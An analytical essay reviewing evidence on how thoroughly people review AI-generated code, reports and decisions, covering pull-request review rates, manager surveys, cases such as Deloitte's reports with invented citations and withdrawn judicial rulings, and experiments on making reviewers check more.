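Much of the fall in comments per line comes from larger pull requests. The average human-reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it in June 2026. Multiplying comments per line by these averages gives about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without detected AI use. Reviewers therefore wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request and had far more lines to read. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally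 read, so the amount of reading may have grown less than the line counts did.

Many AI tools also leave no trace, so the group without detected AI use surely includes some AI-written code. This may partly explain why the two groups look alike.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the review rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points below the rate for others. But when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of core contributors, the gap disappeared. In June 2026 the weighted rates were 78.1% with AI and 78.2% without.

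In an invented example, one project has 20 contributors and reviews 90 of the 100 AI-written changes it merges. Another has a single contributor, who reviews 30 of 100. Pooling the changes gives a review rate of 60%. Weighting each project by its number of contributors gives 87%, because the second project then gets only 1/21 of the weight.

The contributor-weighted rate describes review habits in the projects where most developers work, and it gives little sign that those projects review AI-written code less often. The pooled rate is the chance that a randomly chosen change was reviewed. It is the better guide to how many errors get through, because a defect does damage even if it comes from an unusual project.

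The few high-volume accounts made 4.7% of merged changes in early 2024 and about 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Across all groups, the share of merged changes that a human had reviewed fell from about 76% to 68%, although it rose slightly for ordinary accounts without detected AI use. Unreviewed merges rose from roughly 4,000 a month to 16,000, partly because some of the projects weren't active in 2024. In the 332 repositories active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' changes in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues classified these accounts by volume alone, so some of their code may not be AI-written.

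### AI systems as reviewers

At the company with the mandate, AI reviews became much more common as human reviews became less so. Whether more errors got through depends partly on how many the AI reviewer caught. Suppose, for simplicity, that silent human approvals catch nothing, and that a human review with a comment catches 40% of the errors. Let *a* be the share that an AI review catches, and assume that human and AI reviews are independent of each other. The share of errors that escapes both is then

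before: (1 − 0.39 × 0.4)(1 − 0.19*a*)

after: (1 − 0.21 × 0.4)(1 − 0.84*a*)

The two are equal when *a* is about 12%, so an AI reviewer would need to catch only about one error in eight to make up for the lost human reviews. The threshold is low because those reviews covered a minority of changes. If they caught 60% of errors, the AI would need to catch about 18%. It would need to catch slightly more if silent approvals also caught some errors.

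An error counts as caught here only if someone fixes it. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human review comments but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both run on the same model. Its reviews would then add less than this calculation suggests.

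Chowdhury and colleagues looked at pull requests written with AI agents. When only AI reviewers had commented, 45% were merged, compared with 68% when only people had. Pull requests that no person commented on may have been unwanted, so the difference doesn't show that AI reviewers are worse at finding errors. The researchers also read the AI comments on the 98 abandoned pull requests in the AI-only group and found that in 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantive problem. They blame this noise for the abandonment, but they didn't score the comments on pull requests that were merged, which may have been just as noisy.

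An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily save people work, either. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied an AI reviewer that GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, introduced in February 2025. They used another staggered comparison to follow 689 maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, as they started using it. The maintainers then handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each.

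Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level. Submissions from automated accounts, most of which follow fixed rules and don't use a language model, kept rising. People's changes were merged slightly faster when the AI had reviewed them, while changes from automated accounts were merged more slowly. Maintainers may have adopted the tool because they expected to be busier, so it may not have caused all of the extra work. Xu and colleagues measure workload and speed, but not how many defects the new arrangement let through.

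### What merges, reverts and fixes can show

He and colleagues look for signs of lower quality and find no evidence of a sudden fall. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which they treat as essentially flat. They note that this share is weak evidence of quality, because the reviews that decide what gets merged had changed too. They put more weight on what happened after the merge.

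At the usage levels of April 2026, the researchers estimate that each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell by about a fifth. For users affected by broken features, the number of reverts matters more than the share.

AI-labelled pull requests were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, that is, to undo an earlier change. This suggests that people rarely use AI, or rarely apply the AI label, when they undo a change. The figure doesn't measure how often AI-labelled pull requests were later undone themselves, so it isn't evidence that AI-written changes last longer.

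Even a perfect count of later reversals would cover only the errors that somebody found:

reverts per merged change = undetected errors per change × share that someone notices × share of those that the team undoes

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 4% of merged changes contain a serious error, people notice half of these errors, and the team reverts half of the changes in which they notice one. Then 1% of merged changes are reverted. If the share with a serious error rises to 6% but people notice only a third of the errors, the revert rate is still 1%. A flat revert rate could therefore mean either that quality held up or that it fell while people became worse at noticing errors.

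When fewer people have read the code, people could plausibly notice fewer problems, because fewer of them can recognize that it is malfunctioning or work out which change caused the trouble. A crash may show up within minutes, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The AI-written share at this company rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so much of that code had been in use for less than six months.

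Teams may also undo a smaller share of the errors they notice, since AI makes it easier to write a fix instead. That would lead to more bug fixes, and bug fixes per developer did rise to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. But the company may have used its new capacity to fix old bugs. Part of the rise could also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, since the researchers identified fixes mainly by their titles. Without the company's bug reports, they couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old code or new.

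The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair their own AI-written changes. Within seven days of an AI-labelled change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after another change. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier. The researchers' formal estimate of the excess in fixes is 0.3 points (p = 0.78). That implies a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the data can't rule out a modest increase in repairs. The test also misses errors that a colleague fixed or that surfaced after the seven days.

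There is therefore reasonable evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but much less evidence about slow or hidden damage. He and colleagues say that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how hard the code is to maintain, and that they can't rule out harm to quality.

Earlier work gives some reason to expect such costs. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which lower participation in code review predicted more defects after release. The study predates AI coding agents, and projects that review more may also be more careful in other ways. For AI-written code, He and colleagues cite research finding that open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor had a short-term gain in speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on code written with AI found it no harder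 to maintain. These last two studies are about the quality of AI-written code, not the effect of skipping review.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues that comes closer to supplying what is missing. An organization would record the severity of each defect and how long it took to find, then compare how much human and automated review faulty and sound changes had received. The comparison could still mislead because teams review risky changes more often, which could make reviewed code look worse than unreviewed code. Randomly selecting some low-risk changes for full review would avoid that problem.

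### From code to budgets and hiring

The workload finding is the most likely to carry over to managers. At the company with the mandate, the number of pull requests to review doubled, but the median reviewer wrote only as many reviews as before, and reviewers approved the extra pull requests without comment. A finance director whose staff start sending her twice as many AI-drafted analyses has the same problem, and she can approve an analysis without comment just as easily. This can happen if she just runs out of time, even if she trusts the AI no more than before.

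The reassuring results carry over less well to other kinds of work, because code has other safeguards. Programmers write automated tests, which run the software and compare its output with the expected result, often before anyone can merge a change. Suppose these tests catch 70% of errors whatever the reviewer does, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 40% to 20%. The share of errors that escapes both rises from 18% to 24%. Without the tests, it rises from 60% to 80%. The proportional increase is the same, but if both cases start with the same number of errors, more than three times as many additional errors get through without the tests.

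A budget has few equivalent checks. Software can confirm that the columns add up and that last year's figures match the ledger, but no test can show that a sales forecast is sensible or that a department needs four more people. When actual spending later differs from the budget, the cause may be a bad assumption, a price rise or a manager's change of plans. It may take months to find out which, if anybody tries. Some errors also tend to be reported in only one direction. For example, a vendor will complain about an underpayment but is much less likely to report an overpayment.

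Hiring mistakes are even harder to find and correct. A poor hire may become apparent after several months, when few people will remember what the AI's summary said about the candidate. If the summary left out the best candidate's experience and the manager rejected her, the company will probably never discover the mistake or learn from it. A company also can't undo a hire by restoring what was there before, as a programmer can with a code change. So a low rate of discovered errors in budgets or hiring would be even weaker evidence of good decisions than a low revert rate is of good code.

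## Surveys and documented failures of sign-off

Software vendors, consultancies and a few academics have run many surveys asking managers how often they check AI work and whether a mistake has ever caused them problems. Managers can answer these questions even when their company can't count the errors in its budgets. Lawyers, journalists and outside experts have also exposed some bad approvals in enough detail to show who produced the work, who approved it and who found the problem. Both kinds of evidence miss errors that nobody has found.

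### What leaders and workers report

ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports on a survey of UK business leaders by GWI, a market research company. In the survey, 56% said they had at some point relied on an AI's findings for a major decision and later found them to be wrong or misleading. The reported consequences included internal rework (just under 40%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%). The article gives no sample size. GWI also has a stake in the results, because it sells the kind of evidence its chief executive recommends, which is evidence from real people at scale.

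Of the leaders, 29% said they verify AI output "most of the time", 31% said they check only occasionally, and 36% said they cross-check with a different AI tool. These shares add to 96%, so they may be alternative answers to a single question. If so, some of the leaders who use a second AI tool might do so every time, and the figures would not show that the other 71% seldom check. Only 20% thought the employee who used the output should answer for a bad decision, while 22% chose the AI provider.

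The largest academic survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In it, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes). 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI, including 25% who said it happened rarely.

In the survey, 56% of employees said they verify AI output most of the time or always before using it. If the same people answered this question and the one about skipping verification, at least 22% of employees usually verify but have also skipped it. The researchers suspect that people under-reported careless use, even though the survey was anonymous. Most of these employees were presumably using AI for their own work, so the answers describe people producing work at least as much as managers approving it.

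Datarails, which sells finance software, commissioned a survey of 270 finance leaders. The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* reports that 96% of them spend at least a tenth of the working day verifying or correcting AI output. Even with that much checking, they can leave most of the output unexamined if there is enough of it. Similarly, the code reviewers in the previous section reviewed more changes in total but a smaller share of them.

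In another vendor poll, Dataiku's *95% of Data Leaders Admit They Can’t Fully Trace AI Decisions* (2025), only 19% of 812 senior data executives said they always require AI agents to show their work before approval. Dataiku sells a platform for managing AI, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

### What people mean by verifying

Managers who say they verify AI output may have checked it against the source data or may only have asked another chatbot. *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (2026), a survey by the analytics software vendor Databox, covered only about 100 business users, most of them managers or more senior, so its percentages are rough. In the previous month, 86% had done something they called verifying. The most common method was asking a different AI the same question (37%), followed by a rough mental check (32%). Only 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data.

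Databox's survey is more useful here than most because it also tested its respondents. They saw an AI-written business summary containing three errors, alongside the underlying data, and picked out problems from a list that also included three false ones. A quarter found no errors, 51% found one and 5% found all three, which leaves about 19% who found two. On average, they therefore found about 35% of the errors, close to the 41% in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. The list should have made the task easier, since respondents only had to recognize errors that were described to them.

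Respondents who said they recalculate from the source caught nearly three times as many errors as those who ask another AI, according to Databox. The comparison covers a few dozen people at most, and people who recalculate may be better with numbers. It still suggests that the 36% in GWI's survey who cross-check with a second AI may be catching far fewer errors than they think.

Although 69% of the same users often or always used AI for analysis they share with leadership, only 39% fully trusted it for that purpose. Their most common reason for preferring a general chatbot to the AI in their analytics software was speed. Managers can therefore rely on work they doubt, and telling them that AI makes mistakes may not change much because many already know.

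### Why these figures are not error rates

GWI's question covers a leader's whole experience with AI, so the answer depends on how many decisions she has based on it. Suppose each such decision has a chance *p* of turning out to be wrong. After *n* decisions, the chance that at least one was wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For this to equal 56%, *p* must be about 8% if each leader has made ten such decisions, 1.6% for fifty and 0.4% for two hundred. The headline figure could therefore come from an AI that misleads people often or from one that almost never does.

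The same arithmetic applies to a Databox survey, in which 74% of respondents had used an AI number in a decision, report or other shared work and later learned that it was wrong. The figure was 91% among the 44 daily users, whom Databox calls "the most burned", and about 61% among everyone else if the sample was about 100. With the same error rate per use, daily users would reach 91% if they had used AI for about two and a half times as many pieces of work as the others. They very likely have, so the gap doesn't suggest that they are more careless.

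These surveys also lack a baseline, and executives made decisions on bad information before they had AI. In OneStream's *Companies Are Scaling AI on Data They Don't Trust, New Study Finds* (2026), which asked about data of any kind, 47% of more than 350 finance and IT executives said they had made a material decision in the past year on inaccurate, incomplete or outdated financial data. That makes 56% over an unlimited period look less remarkable, though OneStream sells software for managing financial data and so has a reason to publicize the problem.

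Survey results can vary greatly with wording and sampling. La Fosse, which sells recruitment and training, commissioned the polling company Censuswide to survey 2,020 people in UK technology jobs. Workplace Journal's *Senior leaders most at risk of causing AI errors in UK businesses* reports that 93% of the senior executives surveyed had made decisions based on flawed AI outputs.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
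|---|---|---|---|
| GWI | UK business leaders | A major decision on an AI insight that proved wrong | 56% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | A mistake at work because of AI | 56% |
| Databox | About 100 business users | A wrong AI number in a decision, report or shared work | 74% |
| La Fosse | Senior executives in UK technology | A decision based on flawed AI outputs | 93% |
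| OneStream | Finance and IT executives | A material decision on bad financial data of any kind, past year | 47% |

Surveys also can't distinguish errors that escaped review from errors that review caught. *AI Slop Crisis* (2026), a survey by Resume.org, which sells career services, reports that 70% of 1,146 US managers had seen their direct reports make AI-related mistakes in the past year. A manager who caught a mistake in a draft and sent it back counts toward the 70% in the same way as one who learned of the mistake from a client.

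Employees who check AI output more carefully could report more mistakes even if they make fewer, because they can only report mistakes they know about. In Australia, 57% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, compared with 66% globally, according to the country summary by University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025). Yet 59% of Australians reported making mistakes because of AI, compared with 56% globally. One country is weak evidence, and Australians may use AI for different tasks.

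Some surveys ask people to guess about errors they never saw. Macabacus, which sells tools for reviewing financial documents, polled its own users. According to Under30CEO, 62% thought that an AI mistake had reached a customer or a senior colleague in the past year, and 46% suspected that a mistake had gone unnoticed in finished work. These answers measure respondents' worry, which may be justified, but not how many errors went unnoticed.

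### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, for a total of A$440,000, to examine the rules and software the department uses to penalize jobseekers automatically. The Department of Finance describes the contract as an independent assurance review that included an in-depth look at the system's code.

The department published the 237-page report on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, then found up to 20 errors in it. The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* describes the first one he noticed, a nonexistent book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor. He had never heard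 of the book, and its title was outside her field. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment.

Rudge alerted the media. When a journalist passed on his concerns, a deputy secretary at the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte for a response and an assurance by the end of that day. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

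The department published a corrected version on 3 October, 13 weeks after the original. It disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. According to the disclosure, quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, the department licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account. Deloitte didn't say that AI had caused the errors. The corrected version also needed correction, and the department replaced it in February 2026, according to a note on the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

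Deloitte and the department had both approved the report before Rudge read it, Deloitte by delivering it and the department by accepting and publishing it. Deloitte said that human experts had extensively reviewed the final product, according to NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*. Those experts may well have read every page, but they can't have looked up every reference and acted on the result, because a search for the book would have revealed a problem.

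Checking a small sample of references would probably have been enough to catch the problem. If one reference in ten was invented, a reviewer who looked up ten at random would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one fake, and looking up twenty would have raised that to 88%. The check would have taken perhaps an hour in a six-month project. Each organization may also have assumed that the other had checked the references, and a client who pays a large firm for assurance has an obvious reason to assume this.

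It is less clear whether the errors changed a decision. The department said the substance of the report stood and the recommendations were unchanged, and Deloitte stood by its findings. Both had an interest in saying so. Rudge thought the invented quotation was serious because the report effectively audited whether the department was obeying the law.

He also noticed that the corrected version often replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. He thought this suggested that the original claim had never been based on any particular source. If he's right, nobody checked whether the claims were true when replacing the references.

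### A second Deloitte report, with wrong totals

A similar case arose in Western Australia in 2026. The state government had paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three of the state's public universities. The report contained invented references, and one link included text showing that it had come from ChatGPT. Deloitte had disclosed that it used AI to gather research, summarize information and proofread.

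This report also had errors that anyone could have found with a calculator. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, gives two examples. For a merger of Curtin University and the University of Western Australia in the high-cost scenario, the report listed costs of $514 million and $145 million, which add up to $659 million, but gave a total of $399 million. For a merger of all three universities in the low-cost scenario, it listed $396 million and $116 million, which add up to $512 million, but gave a total of $823 million.

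A minister who read only the totals would have thought that the second plan cost about twice as much as the first, when by the report's own figures it cost less. These mistakes may not have come from AI, since people also paste wrong numbers into tables. But they show that either nobody with the power to stop the report added up the figures, or anyone who did so did not get them corrected.

Deloitte called the errors minor, and officials accepted that they didn't change the core modelling or findings. But the government demanded its money back and suspended Deloitte from most state contracts for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. The government is still pursuing the merger and plans to examine the report's data alongside new information.

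### Two federal judges

Judges, like managers, sign work that their staff have drafted. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings because of errors in them. Both explained what happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October.

In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT to research a shareholder lawsuit, against the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. The ruling, issued on 30 June, misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that didn't appear in them. In Mississippi, a clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

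Both judges' offices had a review procedure that included a citation check, but both judges said that the rulings, which were published in their names, went out before the review was complete. Nothing in the filing system stopped the unreviewed drafts. This failure differs from Deloitte's, where the firm said that a review had taken place.

Lawyers for the losing side found the errors, within about two days in Mississippi and about three weeks in New Jersey. They had a strong reason to read closely, knew the record and could look up each case. Few managers' decisions are read by someone with the same motive and knowledge. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, so the errors didn't change the immediate result. He also began requiring his staff to attach printed copies of the cited cases to final drafts, which is close to the "hard" evidence that the superior in Aghion and Tirole's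 model could demand before signing.

### Cigna's batch denials

Other empty approvals involved no generative AI. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the US health insurer Cigna used for certain tests and procedures. The software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for that test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could reject it as medically unnecessary. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for that reason.

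The company's doctors signed the rejections in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or one minute for every 50.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software that used no AI and sped up payments to doctors for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said patients had already received the treatment, so nobody went without care. Policyholders sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

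The speed shows that no one really reviewed individual claims, but it doesn't show how many rejections were wrong. If the software's list was good, most of the rejections may have been correct under the policies. Appeals would expose only some of the mistakes, because a patient has to dispute the bill first. When Cigna's staff considered adding one test to the system, they estimated that about 5% of patients would appeal.

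### Robo-signing and what AI adds

The best-known case of people approving documents in bulk without checking them, which the press called robo-signing, is also older than generative AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, US mortgage companies took homeowners to court in large numbers. In many states a court could order a foreclosure based on an affidavit, in which an employee swore that he personally knew the loan records and that the borrower owed the stated amount. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of what they said, which is about one a minute in a month of 21 eight-hour days.

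Homeowners' lawyers uncovered the practice by questioning Stephan under oath. The most obvious false statement was his claim to have checked, so they didn't have to find a wrong figure first.

In April 2011, federal bank regulators published a review of about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 mortgage companies. They found serious failures in how the companies had prepared and notarized affidavits. But the borrowers in those files were generally far behind on their payments, and the examiners found only a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. The examiners worked mostly from the companies' own records, so they could have missed wrongly applied payments and improper fees. In the earlier identity, *q* was close to zero, but *e* also seems to have been low, at least for whether the borrower was in default.

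The cases of Stephan and Cigna's doctors show that managers can sign without looking even when AI isn't involved. Giving one person far more approvals than she can examine and rewarding the company for speed is enough. Patrick Hall, who teaches at George Washington University, told American Banker in *Another potential AI problem* that companies will always be tempted to remove people from the review, because paying for both the AI and the reviewer costs more. Mortgage companies faced the same temptation even though they weren't paying for AI.

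High volume can't explain Deloitte's errors or the judges' rulings, because each involved a single important document and at least some time to check it. In these cases, AI probably added an unfamiliar kind of mistake. An affidavit in a foreclosure case took its figures from a database, so it was about as accurate as the database. A language model can invent a book, a case or a quotation and present it exactly as a careful writer would. A junior lawyer might misread a case but would rarely make one up, so skipping the citation check used to be less risky for a judge.

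The look of a document has also become a worse guide to the work behind it. Observer's *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026), which draws on a poll by Knit, a vendor of research tools, argues that a polished research presentation used to be a sign that skilled people had spent weeks on the question. AI can now produce one in an afternoon from a badly designed survey. Busy managers who approved work because it looked professional were never really checking it, but their shortcut was more reliable when only competent people could produce professional-looking work.

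AI can also produce work that used to take too long to write, and in the volumes that robo-signers handled. On 1 October 2026, Google paused most new submissions to a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws in its open-source software, because its engineers were spending their days sorting through a flood of automated reports, most of them invalid. A manager mostly can't refuse work from her own staff in this way.

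### Which failures become known

Fabrications are among the easiest errors for an outsider to prove, because the outsider can check whether a book exists or a judgment contains the quoted words. Both Deloitte reports cited invented sources and both judges' rulings contained invented quotations, so these cases could give too much weight to fabrication as a danger of AI work. As Observer points out about research, a survey of the wrong customers or a correlation presented as a cause can lead to bad advice even when every number is accurate and every source is real.

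Outsiders discover some kinds of error more easily than others, so the known failures can give a distorted picture of which kinds are most common. Suppose, for example, that 100 reports contain serious errors, 20 of them invented sources and 80 of them faulty methods. If outsiders discover half of the invented sources but only one in twenty of the faulty methods, they will find ten reports with invented sources and four with faulty methods. Invented sources would then account for about 71% of the known failures but only 20% of all failures.

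Discovery also depends on who gets to read the document. The Australian department put its report on a public website, where someone who knew Crawford's work could come across it. The judges' rulings went straight to opposing parties who had lawyers. A company's internal budget reaches neither kind of reader, and a company that finds a costly mistake in its budget has good reasons to keep quiet. This probably explains why the detailed cases come mostly from governments and courts, even though far more AI-written documents must pass through companies.

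The bank regulators came closest here to measuring a failure rate, because they reviewed a sample of files without waiting for complaints. A company could do the same by picking a few dozen approved AI documents at random and having someone with enough time check them against the sources.

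## Trials of ways to make people check

A trial can show how many more errors people would have caught by checking more, which surveys and known failures can't. Researchers get some randomly chosen reviewers to check more, then compare the errors they catch with those the other reviewers catch. If the first group catches more, lack of checking was letting some errors through. If it doesn't, the extra checking didn't help, at least with the errors in the trial.

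Trials also need to count how much good work reviewers reject, because a reviewer can stop more errors just by rejecting more of everything.

The people in these trials were mostly students, pilots, online workers and programmers. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues comes closest to a trial on managers, because its labels changed how much responsibility some managers took, but it didn't test a way to make them check more. The choice of participants may matter a lot. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that five of the nine studies that found automation bias had used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. A measure that helps online workers with no stake in the task may therefore do less for a finance director who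 already cares about the budget.

### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

A manager who expects to explain her decisions later has more reason to check, because she has more to lose from a missed error. Much of the early research on this used a flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, describes the task. Students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid told them when to press a button. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

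In the first of Skitka's experiments, half of the 80 students worked with the aid and half without it. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.2 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. But they made fewer errors over the whole session, about 11 compared with 16, because the aid was right about everything else.

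Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who *felt* accountable were more likely to verify the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers didn't assign that feeling at random, and careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability for accuracy. Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation lists their experiment among those in which accountability improved performance.

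Pilots may have had little room to improve, since they already answer for people's lives. Managers who sign budgets are already somewhat accountable too, though usually for how the budget turns out rather than how they reviewed it. Accountability can even encourage reliance on AI. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest that managers may expect those who hold them accountable to value an algorithm's advice for its objectivity. A manager who worries about blame might then find it safer to follow the AI.

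### Warnings, orders and training

Skitka's second experiment compared three kinds of training on the same simulator. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they must. A third group was also told to verify everything, and learned how people over-rely on automation and how to avoid it. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

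Students who were told they could verify followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average. Those who were told they must verify followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who learned about over-reliance followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. The word "Verify" made no detectable difference, which is discouraging for companies that put a line under every AI answer telling people to check it.

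The training didn't help students notice the events that the aid missed. A manager has the same difficulty with a cost that the AI left out of a budget, because nothing on the page prompts her to check it. The experiment also didn't record how often the students looked at their gauges. The trained students may have looked more often, or they may only have trusted the gauges more when the aid disagreed. The report also doesn't give the number of correct instructions that each group ignored, so we don't know how much good advice the training led students to reject.

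### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A manager who works out her own answer before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. Otherwise, she may just look for reasons why the AI's answer could be right.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of measure in 2021. According to the table of studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), their participants made decisions about nutrition, and some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that making people decide first reduced overreliance, but that participants preferred and trusted designs that didn't require it. Managers who choose their own review software might therefore pick a version that leads to less checking.

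People who have already decided may also be slow to take good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing ratings from an AI, some of which contained planted errors. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. About 11 of 312 ratings moved towards a planted error, and about 154 of 960 moved towards a correct AI rating. Some of the experts presumably agreed with the AI already, and no comparison group saw the AI's ratings first, so these figures don't show how much deciding first affected the experts' willingness to revise.

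The main drawback is that a manager who works out the whole budget before opening the AI's draft saves no time. She could write down a rough total instead, but that catches only large errors. If her estimates are typically off by 10%, she can't tell a 3% error in the draft from an error in her own estimate.

### Making each check cheaper

Reviewers may also check more if each check takes less time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI system as the reviewer, looking up one line in a company's accounts takes 3 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine lines of a draft takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. If a direct link to each source cut a lookup to 1 minute, that threshold would fall to 1.5%, so checking could remain worthwhile after the AI had improved.

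The best-known experiments on the effort of checking are by Vasconcelos and colleagues and predate current systems. Other research had found that explanations often make people accept an AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones. According to a later paper, *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. A route marked through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall, but a paragraph on why next year's sales should rise by 8% is not.

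More recent work with language models fits this account. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found explanations can increase people's reliance on a model's answers, while sources can help them reject wrong ones. If the source is a purchase order, the software should take the price directly from the company's records, because an AI that misread the order could repeat its mistake when quoting it.

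Some AI work takes a long time to check. Patrick Hall described to American Banker a hypothetical case in which an AI prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. He said the bank would probably spend less if someone prepared the documents without AI.

### Paying for accuracy or for errors found

Two of the experiments discussed earlier gave conflicting results on whether payment helps. A small bonus had no effect on Beck and colleagues' workers, while payment and feedback together made Shaw and Nave's participants reject about twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers.

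A third set of experiments supports paying people for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), payment made participants more likely to override AI advice. In the fourth study, it increased the number of correct answers only when people had received AI advice. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, apparently by mistake.) Payment also made people more willing to say they didn't know, but those with AI advice remained less willing than those without it. The equivalent for a manager would be escalating a memo she couldn't judge.

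All three experiments paid for correct answers, not for each error found. Paying per error gives managers little reason to check when the AI is good. Suppose a manager finds 40% of errors and earns $20 for each. If 10% of memos contain an error, she earns an average of 80 cents per memo she checks. If the AI improves and only 1% contain one, she earns 8 cents for the same work. She would also have a reason to flag anything doubtful unless the company charged her for false alarms.

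### Planting errors

A company could add errors to the work under review, so that reviewers still find something when the AI makes few mistakes. Airports have done this for years. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags, and the screeners soon learn whether they spotted them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get and measures how many threats they find. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

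Screeners at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught an average of 88% of the planted threats. But 51 screeners who examined a sample of the images judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all of those images, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. The flawed images therefore probably don't account for the whole score, but they may raise it by several points. The researchers say that planting threats could improve detection, but they studied how realistic the images are and didn't compare screening with and without planted threats.

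Planting errors might help a manager catch a larger share of errors even if she looks no harder. In the signal-detection example from the experiments section, the manager missed 56% of the errors when 2% of memos contained one. If the company adds about nine flawed memos to every 100 real ones, about 10% of the memos she sees are flawed. She then queries more doubtful memos and misses 24% of the errors.

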